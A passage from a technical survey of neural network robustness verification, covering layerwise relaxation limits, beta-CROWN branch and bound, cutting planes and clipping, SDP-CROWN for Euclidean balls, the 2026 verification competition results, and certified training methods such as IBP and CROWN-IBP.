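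Relaxing a whole layer at once has a limit as well. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider the tightest possible method of this kind, which takes the smallest convex region containing each layer's inputs and outputs. Their counterexample has inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and first computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$

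and then the output $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The reachable pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ form a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two spikes along the axes that end at $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. On all of these pairs the output is at least 1. But any convex region that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint, $(1, 1)$, where the output would be 0. The constraints for later layers cannot exclude that point, because each describes only its own layer and has to allow every input that the previous one passes on. The certified lower bound is therefore at most 0.

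The error can be made arbitrarily large, for instance by scaling up the last layer. Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that treat any fixed number of consecutive layers together, and to sigmoid and tanh networks. Unlike triangle relaxations, layerwise joint relaxations can be made exact by adding a suitable set of polynomially many ReLU neurons to the network, which leaves its function unchanged. Every continuous piecewise linear function therefore has some network that such a relaxation bounds exactly.

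## Splitting, cuts and joint constraints

On the example network, even the best slopes leave a slack of 0.5, because the triangle for $a_2$ allows values that no input produces. A verifier can avoid the triangle by treating the neuron's on and off cases as separate problems. In each case the ReLU is linear, so it needs no relaxation. If both cases have a positive lower bound, the whole ball is safe. If one does not, the verifier splits another neuron within that case and continues, a search known as branch and bound.

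### Choosing the neuron

With the optimised limits $y_1 \in [0, 3]$ and $y_2 \in [-2, 2]$, the backward run on the example reaches $3.75 - 1.5a_1 - 0.5a_2$. Splitting $z_2$ replaces the chord for $a_2$ with an exact formula:

| Case | $a_2$ | Linear bound on the margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | at most $z_2/2 + 1$ | $1.75 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | 0.25 |
| $z_2 \ge 0$ | $z_2$ | $2.25 - 1.25x_1 - 0.25x_2$ | 0.75 |
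| $z_2 \le 0$ | 0 | $2.25 - 0.75x_1 - 0.75x_2$ | 0.75 |

Both cases give the true minimum. The slack identity shows that all of the slack at $(1,1)$, where the unsplit bound is smallest, comes from $z_2$, so $z_2$ is the neuron to split. Splitting $z_1$ instead would leave the bound at 0.25, because the chord for $z_1$ is already exact at that corner.

However, the identity does not fully predict how much a split will help. At $(1,1)$ the neuron $y_2$ contributes nothing, yet splitting it also gives a bound of 0.75. When $y_2$ is on, $b_1 + b_2 = 2a_1$, so $a_2$ cancels and its loose chord no longer affects the bound. When $y_2$ is off, the bound is 1.75. A split changes the coefficients of all earlier neurons, and their current contributions do not reflect that change. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two common rules for choosing which neuron to split. BaBSR quickly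 estimates how much each split would raise the bound. Filtered smart branching takes the best few candidates from that estimate, runs bound propagation on each and keeps the one that improves the bound most.

A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the example's square along $x_2 = 0$ and recomputing the limits gives bounds of 0.53 and 1.86, which certifies the network too. This works well for a controller with a few inputs, but halving the range of one of an image's 3,072 pixel values barely tightens the bounds.

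### Adding the split to the backward run

The calculation in the table above minimises each linear bound over the whole square, ignoring the constraint $z_2 \ge 0$ in the on case. This is harmless here because the minimum is at $(1,1)$, where $z_2 = 0$. In general, the minimum may lie at an input that belongs to the other case.

Recomputing the limits of the second layer shows what can go wrong. In the on case $a_2 = z_2$, so

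$$y_2 = a_1 - z_2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}z_1 + 1 - z_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{2}x_2 + 1.$$

Over the whole square this reaches 3, at $(-1, 1)$, whereas the upper limit before the split was 2. The limit is worse because the formula that replaced the relaxation is exact only for inputs in the on case. The input $(-1, 1)$ belongs to the off case, since $z_2 = -2$ there.

Wang and colleagues' method, beta-CROWN, solves this with a multiplier. Suppose the backward run has produced a function $L(x)$ that stays below the margin, and the current case requires $z_j \ge 0$. For any $\beta \ge 0$ and any input in this case,

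$$L(x) \;\ge\; L(x) - \beta z_j(x),$$

since the subtracted term is never negative. The right side is therefore also a valid lower bound for this case, and minimising it over the whole ball is safe. Inputs on the wrong side of the split have negative $z_j$, so the extra term raises the function there and moves the minimum away from them. For a neuron that is off, the verifier adds $\beta z_j$ instead.

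In the backward run this changes a single number. After the sign rule has produced the coefficient $B_j$ on the pre-activation of neuron $j$, the run continues with

$$B_j - \beta_j \;\text{ if the neuron is on}, \qquad B_j + \beta_j \;\text{ if it is off}.$$

Everything else stays the same. Every $\beta_j \ge 0$ is sound, so gradient ascent can optimise the multipliers together with the slopes.

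For the upper limit on $y_2$, the run starts from $-y_2$, and the multiplier turns the bound into

$$y_2 \;\le\; \big(\beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)x_1 + \big(\tfrac{3}{2} - \beta\big)x_2 + 1 \;\le\; \big|\beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\big| + \big|\tfrac{3}{2} - \beta\big| + 1.$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is 3, and with any $\beta$ from $1/2$ to $3/2$ it is 2, the exact maximum for this case. The effect on the certificate is large:

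| On case, $z_2 \ge 0$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits recomputed with $\beta = 0$ | $[-2, 3]$ | $[-2, 3]$ | $-0.05$ |
| Limits recomputed with the best $\beta$ | $[0, 3]$ | $[-2, 2]$ | 0.75 |

Without the multiplier, the split would have lowered the bound from 0.25 to $-0.05$. Keeping the limits from before the split, which are still valid, also avoids this loss.

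Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same two sums, noting that ordinary bound propagation cannot use $x - y \ge 0$ when it bounds $x + y$ on the square. The constraint leaves the range of $x + y$ at $[-2, 2]$, because $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both satisfy it. It matters for quantities such as $y_2$, whose extremes occur at points that the split excludes.

The multipliers also restore the correspondence with linear programming that was lost after splitting. A linear program can include $z_j \ge 0$ as a constraint, and $\beta_j$ is that constraint's dual variable. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting method solves a problem equivalent to the linear program with split constraints. They report that it made branch and bound up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions that call a linear-programming solver.

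### Completeness and its price

Once the search has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear within each case, and the best multipliers give the exact minimum margin for that case. The case is safe if this minimum is positive. Otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Because the network has finitely many neurons, the search always ends with a proof or a counterexample, at least in exact arithmetic.

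This argument needs the multipliers. Suppose the margin is $0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the verifier splits the only neuron. In the on case the margin is $0.5 + x$, whose minimum over the whole interval is $-0.5$, so the proof fails with no neurons left to split. Setting the multiplier $\beta$ to $1$ changes the bound to $0.5 + x - x = 0.5$, which is exact.

Some combinations of cases contain no inputs at all. If one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ and another $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the first cannot be on while the second is off. Giving both constraints the same multiplier adds

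$$-\beta(x - 0.5) + \beta x = 0.5\beta$$

to the bound, which grows without limit as $\beta$ increases. The verifier can therefore discard the empty case as soon as the bound turns positive. Ordinary bound propagation would miss many such cases and keep splitting them.

No finite number of splits makes tanh or sigmoid linear, but splitting still narrows the intervals, so the bound can come as close to the true minimum as desired. Enough splits can therefore certify a network with a strictly positive margin.

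Splitting $n$ unstable neurons can produce up to $2^n$ cases, so doubling the computing time allows only one more split along every branch. The search is practical when most branches close early. If it is stopped before the end, the smallest lower bound among the remaining cases is still sound, so branch and bound also serves as a stronger incomplete method.

The search does not always finish within the time limit. For a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, the proposer ran alpha-beta-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness problems on six image classifiers trained to be certifiable. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of these problems (5%) timed out. The timeout rate was 6.6% on one network for small photographs and 14.3% on a wider version of it. At a larger radius, with networks trained for that radius, the rate was about 1.3% for both widths.

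### Cutting planes and clipping

Cutting planes, like splitting, can rule out impossible combinations. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for every real input but excludes some of the values that the triangles allow. On the example network, adding the inequality $a_1 + a_2 \le 2$ raised the linear program's minimum to 0.75.

A backward run can use this inequality in the same way as a split. For any $\beta \ge 0$,

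$$3.75 - 1.5a_1 - 0.5a_2 \;\ge\; 3.75 - 1.5a_1 - 0.5a_2 + \beta(a_1 + a_2 - 2).$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ the right side is $2.75 - a_1$. Replacing $a_1$ with its chord gives $1.75 - 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$, whose minimum is 0.75, so one cut closes the whole gap without splitting. Useful cuts are hard to find in a network with thousands of neurons. GCP-CROWN (2022) added general cutting planes to bound propagation, and BICCOS (2024) infers cuts from the branch-and-bound search. Both are part of alpha-beta-CROWN.

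Clipping uses linear constraints to shrink the input region. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, start from the observation that bound propagation produces such constraints as a by-product. For example, CROWN's original bound on the example's margin was $0.85 - 0.6x_1 - 0.5x_2$, with a minimum of $-0.25$. Wherever this function is positive, the network is already proved safe. A violation would therefore need

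$$0.6x_1 + 0.5x_2 \ge 0.85.$$

This requires $x_1 \ge 0.58$, because $x_2$ is at most 1, and $x_2 \ge 0.5$, because $x_1$ is at most 1. These bounds leave only 5% of the square to check.

There is no need to run CROWN again for the hidden neurons. The linear functions that bounded them are still valid, so the verifier only has to minimise them over the smaller box. The stored functions were $y_1 \ge 2x_1$ and $y_2 \ge 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 1$, which are now at least 1.17 and 0.04. Both neurons are therefore on throughout the box, and so is $z_1$. The margin becomes

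$$4.75 - (a_1 + a_2) - (a_1 - a_2) = 4.75 - 2(x_1 + x_2) \;\ge\; 0.75.$$

CROWN failed on this network, but CROWN with one clip certifies it.

Zhou and colleagues call this version relaxed clipping because it replaces the remaining region with the smallest box around it. Their complete clipping keeps the slanted boundary and tightens each neuron's limits directly, with one multiplier per constraint. For a single constraint, the bound is a piecewise linear function of $\beta$ that bends only where a coefficient of the input becomes zero. The best $\beta$ is at zero or at one of those bends, so the method can find it by sorting the bends instead of running gradient ascent. In the bound on $y_2$ above, the bends are at $1/2$ and $3/2$.

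Clipping addresses a practical weakness of beta-CROWN. In principle, beta-CROWN can optimise the limits of every hidden neuron after each split, but Zhou and colleagues note that existing implementations compute them once at the start and keep them fixed, because updating them takes too much computation. On a network with three hidden layers and about 6,200 neurons, full recomputation could take 10 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 seconds for minimising the stored functions over a smaller box. The largest reduction in the number of cases from clipping across their benchmarks was 96%. In their entry for the 2025 competition, the developers described a reduction of over 50% in both problem size and running time for proofs that a controller is stable, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

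### Lines that hold only on a ball

Splits and cuts help least with Euclidean balls, where the box around the ball loosens the bounds on nearly every neuron at once. Chiu and colleagues (2025) instead use the ball itself to calculate the lines. They derive their method, SDP-CROWN, from semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that represents products of variables by a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Full semidefinite verifiers give tight bounds for Euclidean balls but become impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons.

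The formula itself also follows from the multiplier argument used for splits. Suppose a layer's pre-activations $v$ lie in a ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat v$, and the run needs a linear lower bound $g \cdot v + h$ for the weighted sum $c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - g \cdot v \;\ge\; c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - g \cdot v - \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\rho^2 - \lVert v - \hat v\rVert_2^2\big),$$

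because the last bracket is not negative inside the ball. The right side is a sum with one term per neuron, and each term consists of two parabolas that meet at $v_i = 0$. Minimising each term separately gives the constant:

$$h = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\lambda\big(\rho^2 - \lVert \hat v\rVert_2^2\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \varphi_i^2\right), \qquad \varphi_i = \min\{c_i - g_i - \lambda \hat v_i,\; g_i + \lambda \hat v_i,\; 0\}.$$

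SDP-CROWN takes the slopes $g$ from alpha-CROWN and replaces only the constant, so it adds one parameter per layer.

For the earlier margin $M - \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, centred at the origin, every $c_i$ is $-1$ and every chord has slope $1/2$, so $g_i = -1/2$ and $\varphi_i = -1/2$. The best multiplier is $\lambda = \sqrt{n}/(2\rho)$, which gives $h = -\sqrt{n}\,\rho/2$. This is the constant already shown to make the bound exact.

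Deeper layers are harder because a weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in another ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neuron coordinates. For example, the neurons $v_1 = x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $v_2 = x_1 - 0.1x_2$ compute nearly the same thing. On the unit disc, their reachable values form a thin ellipse along the diagonal, and they differ by at most 0.2. The enclosing ellipse is a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$, which allows a difference of 2. This is 10 times larger, and that factor is the condition number of the weight matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor.

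### Fitting the ellipsoid to the bound

Chiu and colleagues (2026) developed affine-image SDP-CROWN for networks on which this enclosure is too loose. The lines now have to hold only for pre-activations of the form $v = Wx + b$ with $x$ in an ellipsoid, which is the affine image that gives the method its name. Each neuron has its own multiplier $\lambda_j$. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the ellipsoid's half-lengths, then $v - \hat v = WDu$ for some $u$ of length at most 1, and therefore

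$$\sum_j \lambda_j (v_j - \hat v_j)^2 = u^{\top} M u \;\le\; \sigma, \qquad M = D W^{\top}\operatorname{diag}(\lambda)\, W D,$$

where $\sigma$ is any number at least as large as the biggest eigenvalue of $M$. This $\sigma$ takes the place of $\lambda\rho^2$ in the constant.

Computing that eigenvalue at every step would be slow. The method uses an upper bound on it that needs only sums over the rows of $M$:

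$$\sigma = \max_i \Big( M_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{l_j}{l_i}\,|M_{ij}| \Big),$$

which is valid for any positive numbers $l_1, \dots, l_n$. The optimiser adjusts these numbers, the $\lambda_j$ and the slopes $g$ together. Further multipliers bring in the neurons' intervals and the old ellipsoid. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ neurons, this makes $2m + n + 1$ multipliers instead of one. In a convolutional layer most entries of $M$ are zero, because two inputs interact only if some window contains both.

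The formula only partly preserves the directions and correlations in the weight matrix, although Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe their method as preserving them. The weights enter the formula only through $\sigma$, so the linear lower bound it produces also holds for every $v$ within the intervals that satisfies $\sum_j \lambda_j(v_j - \hat v_j)^2 \le \sigma$. This region is again an axis-aligned ellipsoid intersected with a box. For the two nearly equal neurons, the best constant in a lower bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v_2)$ with slopes $1/2$ and $-1/2$ is about $-0.10$. The formula gives at best $-0.50$, which the intervals alone already achieve.

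The advantage is that the verifier can choose a different ellipsoid for each bound and ignore neurons that hardly affect that bound. The slopes can also adapt to the ellipsoid. Comparisons of partial versions of the method support this explanation. On networks without special training, optimising the slopes tightened the margin bounds, adding the affine image tightened them further, and optimising the $l_i$ gave the best results.

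The table shows the percentage of test images that each verifier certified against $\ell_2$ perturbations. The last column gives an upper limit from attacks. Beta-CROWN and the new method with splitting had 150 seconds per image.

| Network and radius | alpha-CROWN | beta-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary training, 0.15 | 3 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
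| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, ordinary training, 8/255 | 5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, small Lipschitz constant, 8/255 | 2.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

On ConvLarge, which has 65,000 neurons, splitting adds only 3.5 percentage points to alpha-CROWN, while including the ball adds 61. Splitting helps little because too many neurons are loose for the search to handle them one by one. On CNN-A-Adv, the original SDP-CROWN certifies fewer images than beta-CROWN because its enclosing ellipsoids are poor for that network. The affine-image version certifies more than four times as many images as the original and takes about 25 seconds per image. Cuts contribute little in these tests, and BICCOS certifies at most 1.5 percentage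 points more than beta-CROWN on any network. Chiu and colleagues (2026) left out GCP-CROWN because its procedure cannot generate proper cuts for $\ell_2$ balls.

On the four networks without a small Lipschitz constant, the experiments imposed the affine-image constraint only on the first layer. During the search, the verifier also keeps the multipliers for this constraint fixed at their initial values, so it computes the computationally intensive term only once. Changing either choice could tighten the bounds. With splitting, 14.5% of the images on CNN-A-Adv remain undecided.

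### The 2026 competition

The annual competition compares complete tools, most of which combine several of these techniques. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The organisers ran them on rented cloud machines of equal cost, with a total time limit of six hours per benchmark. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100 and the others received scores in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 problems counted as much as one with 1,080. There was no bonus for speed. The regular track had 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, and the extended track had six more.

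| Tool | Regular track (of 2,400) | Extended track (of 600) | Problems solved, regular track | Answers counted as incorrect, regular track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 600.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 574.0 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 478.0 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | did not score | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 271.3 | 1,991 | 0 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN had also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, comes from Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is one of the organisers. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes largely from a person's instructions.

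Alpha-beta-CROWN came first or tied for first on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks, including eight where it was the sole winner, and on all six extended ones. Its team had proposed at least seven of the regular benchmarks, which could have been an advantage, but those seven included all three on which it fell behind. On one of the three, a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, it solved 59 of 60 problems and Vibecheck solved 53, but the penalty for its one incorrect answer put it behind. The same penalty reduced NeuralSAT's score to zero on sentence classifiers, where it solved 963 of 1,080 problems but gave 86 incorrect answers.

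Worst-case hardness did not always show. One benchmark translates random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks, much as the NP-hardness proof for verification does. Four tools solved all 100. Another rewrites networks into equivalent ones with more unstable neurons, and two tools solved all 120 problems. On ten regular benchmarks, no tool solved everything. The lowest rates were:

| Benchmark | Best tool | Problems solved |
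|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers with certified training | alpha-beta-CROWN | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | alpha-beta-CROWN | 80.0% |
| Traffic signs, networks with binary weights | alpha-beta-CROWN | 80.0% |
| CORA image classifiers | alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck | 84.4% |
| TinyImageNet residual network | Vibecheck | 89.0% |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | alpha-beta-CROWN | 91.7% |

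These rates depend on how the proposers selected the problems. For the certified-training benchmark, they deliberately included 18 problems, out of a total of 60, on which alpha-beta-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, they removed images that plain CROWN could certify. The rates therefore understate how often verification succeeds for the same networks on ordinary test images. On the traffic signs, the tools found violations but did not prove any case safe.

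The result for vision transformers is the hardest to interpret. The tool ACT reported all 200 problems safe, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT came tenth overall and had ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that this may keep it from exposing unsound verifiers. ACT received full points because nobody produced a counterexample to its answers, but the 77 proofs that no other leading tool matched still need independent confirmation.

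## How training changes the tightness of the bounds

Two networks of the same size can differ so much in their weights that a verifier certifies nearly every robust image on one and none on the other. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained pairs of seven-layer convolutional networks with identical architectures. They trained the first of each pair, the teacher, on adversarial examples, and the second, the student, partly on a certified bound. They then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on both. For CIFAR-10 photographs and $\ell_\infty$ balls, the results were:

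| Network and radius | Standard accuracy | Correct and attack failed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of the first 10 images |
| Student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | none of the first 10 images |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image for the teachers. Ten images are a small sample, but three other teachers, on MNIST and TinyImageNet, gave the same result. For the student at 8/255, fewer than 1% of the test images remain undecided, with neither a proof nor a successful attack.

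### What makes a network easy to bound

CROWN loses tightness only at unstable neurons, and the weights determine which neurons are unstable. A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and pre-activation $c$ at the centre of an $\ell_\infty$ ball ranges over $c \pm \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. Take 100 inputs, $c = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. If every weight has magnitude 0.05, the range is $[0.5, 1.5]$ and the neuron adds no error. If every weight has magnitude 0.2, the range is $[-1, 3]$ and the chord rises up to 0.75 above the ReLU. Large weights in later layers then multiply this error in the margin bound.

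The tightness of CROWN's bound depends on how far a pre-activation can move compared with its distance from zero, not on the absolute size of the weights. For example, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights changes neither the function nor the bound.

The signs of the weights also affect tightness, especially for IBP, which cannot account for cancellations such as that of $x_2$ in the example network's $y_1$. CROWN keeps such cancellations at stable neurons, but at unstable ones it keeps them only as far as the slopes of the chosen lines agree. If a ReLU network has no negative weights, nothing can cancel, and IBP is exact on any box because every neuron reaches its minimum at the lowest corner and its maximum at the highest.

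### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training uses gradient descent to look for weights that make the bound itself better. Ordinary training of a classifier minimises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins $g_i$ of the correct class over its rivals:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{-g_i}\Big).$$

The loss falls as any margin rises, so replacing each margin with its certified lower bound $\underline{m}_i$ gives an upper bound on the loss throughout the ball. Worst-case logits, with the lowest possible value for the correct class and the highest for each rival, also give an upper bound. Bounding the margins directly is tighter because it subtracts the logits before bounding the result.

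The example network has a single margin, which gives these losses:

| Source of the margin | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the square | 4.75 | 0.01 |
| Local minimum where PGD often stops | 2.75 | 0.06 |
| True minimum | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| CROWN | $-0.25$ | 0.83 |
| IBP | $-1.25$ | 1.50 |

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises the loss at the input an attack finds, which may be far below the worst case.

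To see what the gradient does to the weights, let $x_2$ enter the example's first layer with weight $s$ instead of 1, so that $z_1 = x_1 + sx_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - sx_2$. For $s$ between 0 and 1, the minimum margin and its two bounds are

$$\text{true: } 2.75 - 2s, \qquad \text{CROWN: } 2.25 - 2.5s, \qquad \text{IBP: } 1.75 - 3s.$$

Training on the IBP bound shrinks $s$, and the network passes the IBP test once $s$ is below 0.58. The slack also shrinks, from 2 at $s = 1$ to 1 at $s = 0$. But the network was already safe at $s = 1$, and shrinking $s$ makes it respond less to $x_2$, which lowers standard accuracy if $x_2$ helps to distinguish the classes.

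A network trained this way suits the particular bound used in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained networks with IBP and then certified them with three methods:

| IBP-trained network | Certified by IBP | By CROWN | By Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 94.2% | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 89.3% | 34.7% | 2.2% |
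| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 26.7% | 17.3% | 8.6% |

On ordinary networks the order is reversed. The likely cause is that a sloping lower line allows negative ReLU outputs, which IBP rules out. This also made CROWN's limits worse than IBP's in the example network. Fast-Lin uses such a line at every unstable neuron and CROWN only at some, which fits the order of the results.

### The CROWN-IBP schedule

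Early in IBP training, the weights are still random and the intervals are very wide. Zhang and colleagues (2019) report that training on the IBP loss alone frequently diverges. Training on a full linear relaxation avoids these loose early bounds, but it can be hundreds of times slower.

Their method, also called CROWN-IBP, uses the bound of the same name, which needs only one backward run from the margins. The training loss mixes three ingredients:

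$$\kappa\,\mathcal{L}\big(g(x_0)\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}\big((1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss at the unperturbed image. The second is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because a weighted average of two lower bounds on a margin is also a lower bound.

Training begins with some ordinary epochs (passes through the training images). During a ramp-up period, $\epsilon$ then grows from 0 to its final value while $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0. The bound therefore comes mainly from the backward run at first, when IBP is loosest, and mainly from IBP later. The weight $\kappa$ typically falls from 1 to 0 or 0.5 over the same period, which shifts the emphasis from standard to certified accuracy.

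Zhang and colleagues (2019) return to IBP because they conjecture that linear relaxations restrict the weights too much at large radii. When they trained a small digit network on Wong and Kolter's bound, the norm of one layer's weights did not grow, and it began to fall when $\epsilon$ reached about 0.2. The share of uncertified images rose. With CROWN-IBP the norm kept growing. At the small radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, they kept $\beta = 1$ throughout.

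At that radius, CROWN-IBP reached 54.0% certified and 71.5% standard accuracy, compared with 44.8% and 60.8% for the tested IBP-trained network with the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached 33.1% and 46.0%, compared with 29.2% and 41.6% for IBP.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with tighter bounds can give worse results. This is surprising because a tighter bound penalises the network less for the verifier's errors. They trained convolutional networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. To score the tightness of each relaxation, they used it to certify one ordinarily trained network, plotted the certified share against the radius, and took the area under the curve. A higher score means a tighter bound.

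| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, $\beta = 1$ throughout | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

The hBox relaxation uses fixed intervals for unstable neurons but substitutes exactly through stable ones. This makes it strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. With perfect optimisation, training with hBox could therefore never end with fewer certified training images, because the best weights for IBP would do at least as well under hBox. The lower result points to the optimiser. (The argument does not cover CROWN, which is not strictly tighter than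 IBP.)

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity. Suppose a network has one input $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, one trainable parameter $w$ and the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + 1$, where $z = x + w$. For $w$ between $-1$ and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP returns it. CROWN's area rule uses the lower line 0 for negative $w$, which also gives 1. For positive $w$ it uses the line $z$, and the bound becomes $w$. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes zero, but the gradient is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so it doesn't reflect the drop. hBox has similar jumps where a neuron becomes stable. Fast-Lin has no such jumps, because its slope $u/(u-l)$, where $l \le z \le u$, tends to 1 as $l$ approaches 0 and to 0 as $u$ approaches 0.

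The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound becomes as the first layer's weights move along the gradient. IBP's bound is piecewise linear along that path. In Fast-Lin and CROWN, each slope is a ratio of limits that depend on earlier slopes, so the bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree grows with every layer. For three linear layers with 100 neurons each, the formula for the degree gives a worst-case limit of 60,000. The formula ignores the sizes of the coefficients, so the actual curve may be much smoother.

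Only IBP has both good properties in the table, which fits the explanation, but five methods are too few to establish it. A more controlled experiment loosened IBP on purpose. One version widened every interval by 1.5 on each side before each ReLU, and the trained network reached 77.3% certified accuracy on MNIST. Another always widened the intervals by less than 1.5, which made it strictly tighter, but the amount jumped as the limits moved, which made it discontinuous. It reached 79.6% with few jumps and 11.3% with a thousand times as many, about the score for answering "1" to every image. Tighter bounds therefore help when jumps are rare, but frequent jumps can ruin training.

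Jovanović and colleagues tried modifying CROWN directly, but none of their modifications beat IBP. Always using the lower line $z$ for unstable neurons removes the switch between lower lines, but adds a jump where a neuron becomes inactive for every allowed input. Using $z$ for inactive neurons as well restores continuity, but makes the bound much looser. Networks trained with either version were worse than those trained with CROWN.

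*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes changing the loss instead, by averaging it over random Gaussian shifts of the weights. The one-parameter example shows why this could help. With a standard deviation of 0.5, CROWN's averaged bound has a slope of $-0.30$ at $w = 0$, so gradient ascent moves $w$ away from the drop. Estimating the average takes extra computation because it requires many shifted copies of the network.

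### Loose bounds for training, tight bounds for proof

Most recent methods use a weakened form of IBP, since the training loss need not be sound when a verifier checks the finished network. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole ball. MTL-IBP adds the adversarial loss and the IBP loss with weights $1 - \alpha$ and $\alpha$. AD-CERT (Melis et al.) replaces the adversarial loss with a term that pushes the student's class probabilities on an adversarial example towards the teacher's on the clean image.

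CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), matches the two networks' internal features instead. Melis and colleagues compare these methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
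| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

The AD-CERT figures come from alpha-beta-CROWN and the others from earlier publications. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, has an architecture that limits how fast its output can change. The CC-Dist paper calls such methods the unquestioned state of the art at 8/255.

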